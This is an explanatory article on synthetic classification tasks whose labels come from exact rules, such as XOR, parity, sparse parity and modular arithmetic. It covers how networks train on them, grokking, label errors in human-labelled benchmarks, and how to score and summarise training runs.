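# Synthetic classification tasks with known correct answers as tests of neural network training

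## What is a classification task with built-in ground truth?

Synthetic classification tasks are small problems that researchers generate by an exact rule to test how neural networks learn. In a classification task, the network must assign each input to a class, and the correct class is called the input's label. In much of machine learning, people supply the labels by looking at photographs or reading texts, but in a synthetic task a formula computes them. The label may be whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones (parity), or the difference between two numbers modulo a prime. The rule that generates the task also fixes the correct label of every possible input, so a researcher can check a trained network against answers that are certain to be right. Thierry-Mieg and Thierry-Mieg (2018) called this property "built-in truth" in *XOR_p*.

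The smallest well-known case is exclusive-or, or XOR. It takes two bits and outputs 1 when they differ.

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A classifier is any procedure that turns an input into a class. The simplest neural classifier multiplies each input by a number, called a weight, adds up the products, and answers 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. With weights α and β and threshold θ, it answers 1 when αx₁ + βx₂ > θ. If one draws the four inputs as the corners of a square, αx₁ + βx₂ = θ is a straight line, and everything on one side of it gets the answer 1. XOR has its 1s on opposite corners, and no straight line can separate them from the other two. The algebra is short:

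- (0, 0) must give 0, so θ ≥ 0.
- (1, 0) must give 1, so α > θ.
- (0, 1) must give 1, so β > θ.
- (1, 1) must give 0, so α + β ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives α + β > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so α + β is greater than θ, which contradicts the last condition.

Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, made the same argument for the reverse of XOR, the function that outputs 1 when the bits agree. Their book *Perceptrons* (1969), about networks with a single layer of adjustable weights, made the limitation famous. Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Papert (1988) replied in *One AI or Many?* that the book had shown something much narrower, and that more than half of it was about what single-layer networks can do.

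Adding one extra unit solves the problem. A hidden layer is a set of units between input and output, each of which computes its own weighted sum and passes the result on. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) gives a solution with a single hidden unit. The hidden unit receives both bits with weight 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only for (1, 1). The output unit also receives both bits with weight 1, plus the hidden unit with weight −2, and has a threshold of 0.5. Its sum is 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), 0 for (0, 0), and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for (1, 1), so the network classifies all four rows correctly. The hidden unit in effect adds a third input, and a plane can separate the classes in three dimensions, though no line could in two.

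### How a network finds its weights

A person can set four or five weights by hand, and training automates the search for good values. Training needs units that respond gradually, because with a hard threshold a small change in a weight usually doesn't change the output. The formula that turns a unit's weighted sum into its output is called the activation function. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (Yang, Arora and Bachmann, 2025) uses the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The activation function must be nonlinear, because a stack of linear layers can do no more than one linear layer.

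Their network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, with no direct links from input to output. That makes six weights and three biases (a bias is an adjustable constant that does the job of a threshold), nine numbers in all. Training starts from random values. The loss measures how wrong the current values are: here it is the average, over the four rows, of (ŷ − y)², where ŷ is the network's output and y the correct label. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight w, how the loss would change if w grew slightly, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers it:

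w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Backpropagation is the standard way to compute the slopes of the loss with respect to all the weights at once, working backwards from the output. The optimiser is the rule that turns these slopes into weight changes, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Plain gradient descent is the simplest optimiser, and Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, is among the most popular.

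Even on four rows, this can take surprisingly long. With η = 0.1, the loss in the runs by Yang and colleagues hovered around 0.25 for some 70,000 epochs (an epoch here is one batch of four rows) before it suddenly fell. A network that outputs 0.5 for every row has a loss of 0.25. The output moved away from 0.5 only once the two hidden units began to behave differently. Rumelhart and colleagues had already explained that hidden units with identical weights receive identical corrections and so stay identical, which is why training has to start from random weights. Yang and colleagues drew all nine starting values from between 0 and 0.1, so their two hidden units started out nearly identical, which probably explains part of the delay. With Adam, the network went through the same sequence of changes much faster.

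Yves Chauvin, a student in Rumelhart's laboratory, used the same task and network layout as the 70,000-epoch runs, with η = 0.25, and needed about 245 presentations on average. With 32 hidden units, the average was about 120. The starting weights, step size and details of the update differed from those in the 70,000-epoch runs, and a training time for XOR is hard to interpret unless these details are reported.

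Training can also fail outright. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times, and training got stuck twice, both times at the same point in a network with two hidden units. The network gave the correct output for two of the four inputs and 0.5 for the other two, and further training made the weights larger without improving the outputs. They called this a local minimum, a point from which every small step raises the loss although better weights exist elsewhere.

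XOR cannot test whether a network has learned anything beyond its examples. Normally a researcher divides the data into a training set, which the optimiser uses, and a test set, which it does not. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. A network that has only memorised its training set labels those inputs correctly but does no better than chance on the test set, while one that generalises labels the unseen inputs correctly too. XOR has four possible inputs and training uses all of them, so, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, none are left for a test set. Larger rule-based tasks avoid this problem. Twenty bits give 1,048,576 possible inputs, and a training set of a few thousand leaves nearly all of them unseen. On some of these tasks, networks do well on the test set only long after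 they have reached perfect scores on the training set, a delay that researchers call grokking.

### Labels from a rule and labels from people

The alternative to built-in ground truth is to collect real data and have people label it, but people make mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious examples, and five crowd workers judged each flagged example selected for review. The average error rate was at least 3.3%, and could be higher because nobody checked the unflagged examples. The rate ranged from 0.15% on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, to about 10% on QuickDraw, which contains sketches.

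On ImageNet, the best-known set of labelled photographs, they confirmed errors in about 6% of the 50,000 validation images. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more thorough check, in which trained annotators went through the whole set again and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the images had several valid labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet class. Text datasets also contain errors. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports substantial errors in the reference answers of every public benchmark it covers for extracting structured data.

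Only some of this is carelessness that more effort would fix. Volkov and colleagues first told annotators to mark every visible object, but the labels then depended on how hard each annotator looked, so the team settled on objects that a viewer notices immediately. That convention is sensible, but another team could reasonably have chosen a different one. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared this relabelling with an earlier one and found that the two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images, whereas XOR has no comparable borderline cases.

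Wrong labels also make the best possible score unclear. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed 15 errors among MNIST's 10,000 test digits, so a classifier that read every digit correctly would score about 99.85%, and a higher score would require matching some of the wrong labels. On the mislabelled images in their study, larger models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and matched the corrected labels less often. When an exact rule assigns the labels and no noise is added, the best score is 100% and any lower score reflects real errors by the classifier.

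Wrong labels also make difficulty hard to judge, because an image that every available classifier gets wrong may be mislabelled rather than hard. Guo took the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in a group got wrong and found that, among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no model named anything present. In a rule-generated task the labels are known to be correct, so if every network fails, the cause must be the networks, their training or the examples they received. The designer can also make the task harder by a known amount, for instance by adding bits.

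### What one can know before training starts

A classification task with built-in ground truth must, at minimum, have a known correct label for every possible input. These labels can come from a rule instead of a list. For example, we can compute the parity of any 100-bit string, even though there are too many such strings to write out.

For some tasks, researchers also know a set of weights that solves the problem, as with the hand-built XOR network above. Knowing the rule doesn't guarantee that such weights exist, because a particular network may be too small to express it. Yang and colleagues confirmed in long training runs that a network with a single hidden unit and no direct links from input to output cannot solve XOR. When a working set of weights is known, failure can be attributed to the training rather than the network's size. Minsky drew on this distinction years later in an online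 comment objecting to the claim that backpropagation had refuted *Perceptrons*. He wrote that almost all of the book is about whether suitable coefficients exist, not whether a training method would find them.

A known solution is rarely the only one, so a trained network may be correct even if it looks nothing like the textbook construction. Yang and colleagues list five quite different sets of nine numbers that reproduce the XOR table, and infinitely many others come arbitrarily close.

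Finally, there may be a proof of how much computation any solution needs. Minsky and Papert considered machines that take a weighted sum of many partial tests, each of which may depend on only some of the inputs, and compare the total with a threshold. They proved that, no matter how many tests it uses, such a machine can compute parity only if at least one of them depends on every input. The minimum is different for other machine designs.

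Even when a small network can solve a task, finding the right weights may take a very long time. *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (Mehta, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that training even a network with two hidden units is NP-complete when the number of inputs can grow. This means that nobody knows an efficient method guaranteed to work on every data set. The result concerns the worst case, so a particular task may still be easy.

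### Two uses for such tasks

One use is to compare training methods. The computer scientist Scott Fahlman maintained a benchmark entry, *XOR*, that collected published training times and described the problem as the most popular learning benchmark in the literature of its day. On the network with nine adjustable numbers, Robert Jacobs reported an average of 538.9 epochs for standard backpropagation and 250.4 for a rule that adapts the learning rate during training. Fahlman's method, quickprop, averaged 24.22 epochs.

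These figures are hard to compare because they vary between studies and depend on what is counted. Chauvin's average for standard backpropagation was 245, less than half of Jacobs's for nominally the same method. On the version with one hidden unit and direct links, Raymond Watrous found that a method called BFGS needed about one-fortieth as many arithmetic operations as backpropagation. The ratio was about 180 when he compared 17 BFGS iterations with 3,063 backpropagation epochs, because each BFGS iteration takes far more computation.

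The other use is to study training itself. Papert argued for something close to this in 1988, when he discussed an XOR network that had needed 2,232 presentations to learn. (This matches the 558 sweeps through four patterns that Rumelhart and colleagues reported for one of their runs.) He thought it more useful to ask why the task took that many presentations, and which tasks would take more or fewer, than to argue about whether the number was impressive or pathetic. He also complained that the new enthusiasm for neural networks rested on "toy-sized problems", with no analysis to show that the performance would carry over to problems of realistic size.

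A small task makes it easier to examine the whole loss function. Mehta and colleagues wanted a near-complete map of a loss function's local minima, so they needed data that no straight line could separate, a network known to fit it, and few enough weights to make the search feasible. XOR met these conditions, but MNIST did not. They found bad minima even for XOR, and the number of minima grew rapidly as they added hidden units. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether XOR has any bad local minima, as *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error* (2019) also describes. They disagreed partly because they were studying different loss functions. They may also have differed on what counts as a minimum. In one of the analyses that Mehta and colleagues review, the bad minima appear only when some weights become effectively infinite. The two stuck runs of 1986,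 in which the weights kept growing, look like examples of this.

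## How are parity and modular arithmetic tasks built?

Parity extends XOR from two bits to n bits. The label is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Fahlman's *Parity* defines the label equivalently as the sum of the bits modulo 2, which is the remainder after dividing the sum by 2. A three-bit task has eight possible inputs.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Number of ones | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
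| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose a classifier receives only x₁. When x₁ = 1, two of the four matching rows have the label 1 and two have the label 0, so the classifier can do no better than chance. Adding x₂ doesn't help, because when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the two remaining rows have opposite labels. In a string of any length, flipping one bit changes the number of ones by one and so changes the label. If even one bit is missing, the inputs that match the known bits therefore split evenly between the two classes. Thornton (1995), in a paper also called *Parity*, describes such tasks as "statistically neutral". In a photograph, by contrast, a patch of fur already makes "dog" more likely than "car".

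In sparse parity, only k of the n bits determine the label, and the network must learn which ones. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, write each bit as +1 or −1, with −1 representing a one, so that the label is the product of the k relevant bits. If the relevant bits in a (5, 2)-parity task are the second and the fifth, the input (−1, +1, +1, −1, −1) has the label (+1) × (−1) = −1. The other three bits are random and do not affect the label.

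In (50, 3)-parity there are 19,600 possible sets of three bits. A classifier that uses two of the right bits and one wrong one gets exactly half of the labels right, which is no better than using three wrong bits. Twenty random examples are usually enough to identify the right set, because each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, and after 20 the average number remaining is about 0.02. A computer could check all 19,600 sets almost instantly. But gradient descent doesn't work through a list of candidates, which is part of what makes the task hard for networks.

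### Subtraction modulo a prime

Thierry-Mieg and Thierry-Mieg wanted a version of XOR with any number of classes. Each input is a pair (a, b) of whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime. The label is c = (a − b) mod p, which means subtracting b from a and adding p if the result is negative. For p = 5, there are 25 possible pairs, and (1, 3) belongs to class 3 because 1 − 3 = −2 and −2 + 5 = 3.

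| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When p = 5, every row and column of the table contains each class exactly once. As with parity, knowing only a or only b therefore leaves all five classes equally likely. With p = 2, the same rule gives the XOR table.

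The classes run along diagonals. Class 3, for example, occupies the three cells where a − b = −2 and the two cells where a − b = 3, with other classes in between. There are 2p − 1 diagonals, nine in this table, and neighbouring diagonals always belong to different classes. No single line separates any two classes, and separating them all takes 2p − 2 parallel lines, or eight here. Separating every cell from every other with a grid would take the same number, four horizontal lines and four vertical ones, and in this sense Thierry-Mieg and Thierry-Mieg call the classes maximally intertwined.

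The modulus is prime so that the task does not break up into easier parts. With a modulus of 6, whether the answer c is odd or even depends only on whether the inputs a and b are odd or even. A network could learn that part, which is XOR again, and narrow six classes down to three without learning the rest of the rule.

Their network receives a and b in one-hot encoding, which represents each of p symbols as a vector with a single 1 and p − 1 zeros. For p = 5, the number 3 becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The two vectors supply 2p inputs to a hidden layer of p units, which feeds p outputs, one for each class. The softmax function turns the outputs into probabilities, and the network's answer is the most probable class. The hidden layer has 2p² weights and p biases, and the output layer has p² weights and p biases, for a total of 3p² + 2p adjustable numbers. That is 85 for p = 5 and 11,285 for p =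 61, the largest modulus in their systematic tests. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights doesn't change the answers, so each solution has p! equivalent arrangements, or 120 for p = 5.

Thierry-Mieg and Thierry-Mieg built the task to compare optimisers and activation functions. The training data suits that purpose because each batch contains 10p² random pairs, so each pair appears about ten times per batch and the network doesn't have to generalise to unseen pairs.

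### Tables of abstract symbols

Researchers can also hide part of the table and have the network fill it in. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) wrote each entry as an equation, a ∘ b = c, trained on a random share of the equations and tested on the rest. Their network was a small transformer, the design behind today's language models. It received every number as an arbitrary symbol and represented each symbol by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The input doesn't show that 4 comes after 3, so the network can learn such facts only from how the symbols combine.

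The symbols are arbitrary, so they need not stand for numbers. Most of the tables in the study use arithmetic modulo 97 and have up to 97² = 9,409 entries. Their rules include addition, subtraction, division, polynomials such as x² + y², and a mixed rule that divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even. Other tables use the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, which gives 120² = 14,400 entries. Two rearrangements are combined by carrying out one after the other, which produces a third. The order matters. For example, swapping the first two objects and then moving all five along by one place gives a different result from moving them first and then swapping.

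The transformer tended to need a smaller share of the table to learn rules in which order doesn't matter, such as x + y, than related rules in which it does, such as x − y. Power and colleagues suspect that this is partly because transformers can easily ignore the order of their inputs. For the network of Thierry-Mieg and Thierry-Mieg, addition and subtraction are the same task, because x and y have separate inputs and renaming each y as p − y (with 0 staying 0) turns one rule into the other. The transformer uses the same symbol for each number in both positions, so y can't be renamed separately from x.

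For some exact rules, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network failed to generalise within the training budget even with 95% of the table. Doshi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, conjecture that networks learn a two-variable rule when it has the form h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)), meaning that one can transform each input separately, add the results and transform the sum. Their experiments fit the conjecture, but they have not proved it. They also built networks by hand for arbitrary polynomials, including some that no trained network had learned. These networks show that some network can compute such polynomials, but because they combine separate parts for multiplying and adding, they do not show that the network that failed could.

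Tables that look different can define the same task. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) compares addition modulo 6 with multiplication modulo 7 without zero. The two match because the powers of 3, taken modulo 7, run through all six nonzero remainders, so multiplying two remainders amounts to adding their exponents modulo 6.

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
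|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Every nonzero number modulo 7 is a power of 3, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. For example, 4 × 5 = 20, which leaves 6 when divided by 7. The exponents of 4 and 5 are also 4 and 5, and their sum, 9, leaves 3 when divided by 6, which is the exponent of 6. Replacing every number in the multiplication table with its exponent therefore gives the addition table modulo 6, so the two tasks are identical for a network that receives only arbitrary symbols. In the same way, multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo any prime p matches addition modulo p − 1. Zero has no exponent, so Doshi and colleagues had to handle it separately in their hand-built multiplication network.

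Power and colleagues found that subtraction and division modulo 97 needed about the same share of the table. The match seems less close for training time. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports that the delay before generalisation was about 3.5 times as long for multiplication modulo 97 as for addition modulo 97. The exact partner of multiplication modulo 97 is addition modulo 96, so this doesn't contradict the equivalence, but the gap is larger than one would expect from changing the modulus by one.

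### Choices that change the task

The equivalence between addition and multiplication disappears when the encoding carries information about the numbers. AlquBoj and colleagues also trained a simple layered network that received its inputs as plain numbers. It generalised on addition but failed completely on multiplication, while a version with learned embeddings generalised on both. The difference is probably because plain numbers are ordered, and under addition neighbouring inputs usually give neighbouring answers. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, used multiplication modulo 67 with factors of up to a million, written as digits in base 1,000. The network cannot treat this task as a table of 67 symbols, because it must also learn which of the million numbers leave the same remainder.

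An encoding can also supply part of the solution. Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, studied sums of N numbers modulo q, a family that includes both parity (q = 2) and the addition of two numbers (N = 2). For N = 16 and q = 97, an existing training method reached 1.1% accuracy, about chance, from a million examples when the network received each number as a symbol. The same method reached 92.6% when the network received each number x as an angle, x/q of a full turn around a circle. Modular addition is rotation on a circle, so the network no longer has to learn that the numbers wrap around. The loss function changed along with the encoding, however, so the encoding may not explain all of the improvement.

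Size is the easiest thing to adjust. With numbers given as symbols, a million examples and a modulus of q = 31, the existing method's accuracy fell from 98.6% for sums of 8 numbers to 38.7% for sums of 32. Raising the modulus had an even sharper effect. For sums of 8 numbers, accuracy was 74.9% at q = 97 and 0.5% at q = 257. Kikuchi and colleagues tested on a random million inputs because even 8 numbers modulo 31 allow some 850 billion, far too many to check in full.

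A larger modulus also usually requires training on a larger share of the table. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with only 11,856 parameters on rules such as (a·b + c·d) mod M, where a, b, c and d are single digits. A run counted as a success if it reached 70% accuracy on unseen inputs. With 2,000 of the 10,000 possible inputs used for training, all ten runs succeeded for M = 8 but only four of ten for M = 10. With 3,000, all runs succeeded for both. Changing the rule to (a + b)·(c + d) made little difference. But difficulty doesn't always rise with the modulus. On the three-digit rule (a·b + c) mod M, with 30% of the table, none of the ten runs succeeded for M = 5, while all ten did for M = 6. Ootani attributes this to 5 dividing the ten digits evenly, which adds structure to the inputs.

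The share of the table used for training affects how long a network takes to generalise as well as how likely it is to do so. Power and colleagues found that when they trained on around 25–30% of the table of rearrangements, removing one more percentage point of the table raised the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. Researchers who want to study grokking therefore keep the share small. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs for addition modulo 97 and holds out the rest, because the delay in generalisation disappears with a larger share.

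Holding out entries also creates false clues. If we remove the row 111 from the three-bit parity table, the remaining rows with x₁ = 1 have the labels 1, 0 and 0, so x₁ = 1 seems to favour the label 0. The same is true of x₂ and x₃, so all three inputs suggest 0 for the missing row, whose correct label is 1. Thornton trained networks with hidden layers of 3 to 80 units on 15 of the 16 rows of four-bit parity, and their average error on the missing row was worse than chance. This is an extreme case, because such random imbalances shrink as the number of training examples grows.

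The designer can generate new random examples at every step, as Barak and colleagues did in their main experiments, rather than reuse a fixed training set. When the number of possible inputs is large enough, the network rarely receives the same input twice, so memorising helps it little. On some tasks, though, fresh examples slow or prevent learning. Charton and Kempe trained networks on multiplication modulo 67, using 600 million examples per run but varying how many were distinct.

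| Distinct examples | Average accuracy | Runs reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Fresh throughout | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

The networks trained on fresh examples always answered 0, which is right about 3% of the time. Those trained on 10 million or fewer distinct examples overfitted, so the useful number of distinct examples lay between the two.

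Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, found a similar effect on (20, 6)-parity. Training on a fixed set of 16,384 strings took about 1,500 steps, compared with more than 2,000 when every step used all 1,048,576 possible strings. Each step on the small set also took far less computation, so the total fell about a hundredfold. They attribute the faster learning to accidental imbalances in the small sample, which make the output layer grow faster and so speed up learning in the first layer. Training first on a small set with random labels gave a comparable speed-up, which supports this explanation. Training times for sparse parity are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many distinct examples were used.

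The training inputs can also be distributed differently from the test inputs. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024) added training examples in which many of the numbers to be summed were zero. Such sums wrap around the modulus less often, and the network learned them first. With these examples, accuracy on modular addition rose from negligible to over 90%. Kikuchi and colleagues, who compared their own method with this one, object that it trains the network on one mixture of inputs and tests it on another. They kept the inputs unchanged and replaced some of the training labels with the sum modulo a multiple of q. For 16 numbers modulo 97, given as symbols, this raised accuracy from 1.1% to 81.9%. Neither method changes the correct labels at test time, so the scores remain comparable.

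The designer can also add noise to the inputs or the labels. Thierry-Mieg and Thierry-Mieg added Gaussian noise of size 0.1 to their one-hot training inputs, so a 1 might become 0.93 and a 0 might become 0.08. Noise this small almost never obscures which symbol was meant, so the label stays correct. Label noise is more serious because it gives some training examples the wrong class. Without label noise, Gaussian elimination, a standard algebraic method, can efficiently recover the relevant bits of a parity task. Even a little label noise makes that method fail, and Barak and colleagues note that researchers believe every method then needs a number of steps that grows roughly like n to a power proportional to k. Their networks could still learn from noisy labels. The designer knows which labels are wrong and can still test the trained network against the correct ones.

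### A parity network built by hand

One can write down weights that solve parity before any training. The network has n hidden units, each receiving all n bits with weight 1, so each computes the number of ones, s. The units differ only in their thresholds. The first switches on if s is at least 1, the second if s is at least 2, and so on up to n, so exactly the first s units are on. The output unit receives the hidden units with alternating weights +1, −1, +1, −1, and answers 1 if the total is at least 1.

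The four-bit input 1011 contains three ones, so the first three hidden units are on, and the output unit receives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and outputs 1. For 1010, two hidden units are on, the total is 1 − 1 = 0, and the output is 0. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) gives a short proof that, in general, the alternating sum is 1 when s is odd and 0 when s is even. The construction is much older. Rumelhart and colleagues drew it as the pattern behind the solutions their networks learned on strings of up to eight bits. In one four-bit run, after 2,825 presentations of each input, the hidden units had learned to count zeros instead of ones. This works equally well because a four-bit string has an odd number of zeros exactly when it has an odd number of ones.

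Rumelhart and colleagues and Fahlman both state that n hidden units are the minimum when there are no direct links from input to output. Fung and Li (2001), in *Minimal Feedforward Parity Networks Using Threshold Gates*, proved this for n up to 4. The step-like threshold units are convenient for a proof but unsuitable for gradient descent. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) shows that n units of a trainable kind, called ReLU, are also enough. (A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum when that is positive and 0 otherwise.)

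Fahlman's entry describes experiments by Gerald Tesauro and Bob Janssens, who gave their networks 2n hidden units so that training would get stuck less often. The hand-built network also works for sparse parity, with only k hidden units, if the weights from all irrelevant bits are 0. Barak and colleagues trained networks of this minimum size, which learned reliably only with batches of at least 16 examples, whereas wider networks could learn from one example at a time.

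## How can one tell that a training method has passed the test?

### Judging a single run

When a task is small, a researcher can run the trained network on every possible input. There are 9,409 pairs modulo 97, for example, and a computer can test them all almost instantly. An exhaustive test leaves no statistical uncertainty and gives a complete list of the network's errors. Researchers who study generalisation usually score only the pairs they held out from training. Hampton, Khan and Khan trained small transformers on 30% of the 12,769 pairs modulo 113 and tested them on all the rest (*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, 2026).

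Long bit strings have too many possible values to check every one. There are about 10¹⁵ strings of 50 bits, and checking them all at a million per second would take about 36 years. The alternative is to test a random sample. In their main experiments on sparse parity, Barak and colleagues counted a run as successful if the network classified 8,192 random strings without a mistake. A network that misclassifies a fraction ε of all strings has a (1 − ε)⁸¹⁹² chance of a perfect score. This chance falls to 5% when ε is about 0.037%, so a perfect score rules out error rates above roughly 0.04% with 95% confidence. For 50-bit strings, an error rate just below that limit would still mean about 400 billion wrong answers.

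In practice, sparse parity leaves less room for error than this. If a network's answer depends only on the three relevant bits, it gives the same answer to every string that shares those bits, so any mistake affects at least one string in eight. The network can make rarer errors only if the irrelevant bits also influence its answer, for instance through small leftover weights that matter only when many of them push the output in the same direction. A random sample might well contain no string where this happens.

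The 95% figure also assumes a single test. A network with an error rate of 0.1% has about a 1 in 3,600 chance of classifying 8,192 fresh strings without a mistake. If the researcher tests it 1,000 times during training and stops at the first perfect score, the chance of a false pass rises to about 24%. A final test on new strings solves this problem.

One must also decide how close an output has to be to its target. For outputs between 0 and 1, Fahlman's benchmark collection suggests the 40-20-40 criterion. An output in the lowest 40% of the range counts as 0, one in the highest 40% counts as 1, and anything in between counts as wrong. Tesauro and Janssens (1988), in *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning*, required every output to come within 0.1 of its target. An output of 0.7 for a target of 1 passes the first criterion but fails the second, so training times from studies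 with different criteria are not directly comparable. Tesauro and Janssens also required the network to be correct on all 2ⁿ inputs of n bits. They thought this might partly explain why training times grew so steeply with n, although they expected exponential growth under a looser requirement too.

Counting the most probable class as the network's answer can be lenient when there are many classes. With 113 classes, the network can be right while giving the correct class a probability of only 2%, as long as every other class gets less.

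### Reaching the threshold and staying there

Test accuracy can rise above a threshold, such as 95%, then fall back and rise again. The first-crossing time is the first training step at which test accuracy reaches the threshold. The sustained time is the step from which it stays above the threshold until training ends.

| Training step | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 12% | 96% | 71% | 97% | 99% |

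In this example, the first-crossing time is 400 and the sustained time is 800. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (Wang, 2026) reports both times because optimisers can rank differently on each. Real runs can fluctuate much more than this example. Wang trained some networks with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. At a high learning rate, their accuracy dipped below 90% between 58 and 82 times after first reaching 95%.

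Hampton and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer 25 times, for 50,000 steps each. All 25 runs succeeded if success means crossing 95% accuracy at any point, 3 if it means crossing and never falling back to 95% or below, and 23 if it means finishing above 95%. In 19 of the 22 runs that fell back, accuracy on the training pairs also dropped to 95% or below at some point, which suggests that training itself had become unstable. Hampton and colleagues had chosen first crossing as their measure in advance and looked at relapses only after seeing the results. They recommend that future studies commit to both kinds of measure beforehand.

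The sustained time also has a weakness, because it depends on when training ends. If accuracy dips below the threshold at the second-to-last test, the sustained time is the last step, however well the network did before that. Measuring it also requires training to continue after the network first succeeds, and many researchers stop there to save computation. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) compromises by requiring accuracy above the threshold in three consecutive tests, which filters out brief spikes but not runs that later collapse. Ootani used the best accuracy at any point in training, so a later collapse doesn't count against a run.

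The interval between tests matters too. Hampton and colleagues tested every 200 steps, so they knew each crossing time only to within 200 steps and could have missed short dips.

### Summarising many runs

A single run is weak evidence about a training method because the outcome depends on chance. Researchers therefore repeat the training with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as its initial weights. On sparse parity, the initial weights matter most. When Barak and colleagues kept the initial weights the same and changed only the random examples, training times varied little.

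Even the same seed doesn't guarantee the same outcome. Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Ootani changed the number of processor threads, which affects only this order, and 49 of 300 runs switched between success and failure. Moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor changed the outcome of 19 of 100 runs. Neither change had a detectable effect on the overall success rate, because runs switched in both directions. Earlier single runs had suggested that the thread count decided whether a network generalised, and that graphics processors suppressed generalisation. Both effects disappeared when Ootani trained with more seeds.

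Failed runs make it hard to state an average training time. Suppose two runs succeed after 100 steps and a third never does.

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | infinite |
| Mean of the successful runs | 100 |
| Median | 100 |
| Average of inverse times, converted back to a time | 150 |
| Mean, with the failure counted as 1,000 steps | 400 |
| Mean, with the failure counted as 10,000 steps | 3,400 |

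The mean of the successful runs is 100, but it leaves out the failed run. The median of all three runs is also 100, as it would be if all three had succeeded. The median becomes infinite once more than half the runs fail.

Tesauro and Janssens averaged the inverses of the times, because a run that never finishes then adds zero to the sum. For the example, the resulting harmonic mean is 3 / (1/100 + 1/100 + 0) = 150. Fahlman points out in his parity entry that this measure favours erratic methods. A method that takes 100 steps every time has a harmonic mean of 100, but so does one with a run of 40 steps, a run of 200 steps and a run that never finishes.

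Tesauro and Janssens's XOR data show the same problem. With other settings equal, one learning rate had a harmonic mean of 99.2 presentations and left 1.2% of runs stuck, while a higher rate had a harmonic mean of 98.7 and left 7.6% stuck. The higher rate has the slightly better mean, although it failed about six times as often.

Fahlman preferred the restart method. The researcher sets a limit on the number of steps, stops any run that reaches it, and starts again with new random weights. The reported time includes the steps from failed runs, so it is close to the time a user would need. If two runs in three succeed after 100 steps and the rest never do, there is on average one failed run for every two successes. The average time per success is then 150 steps with a limit of 100, and 600 steps with a limit of 1,000.

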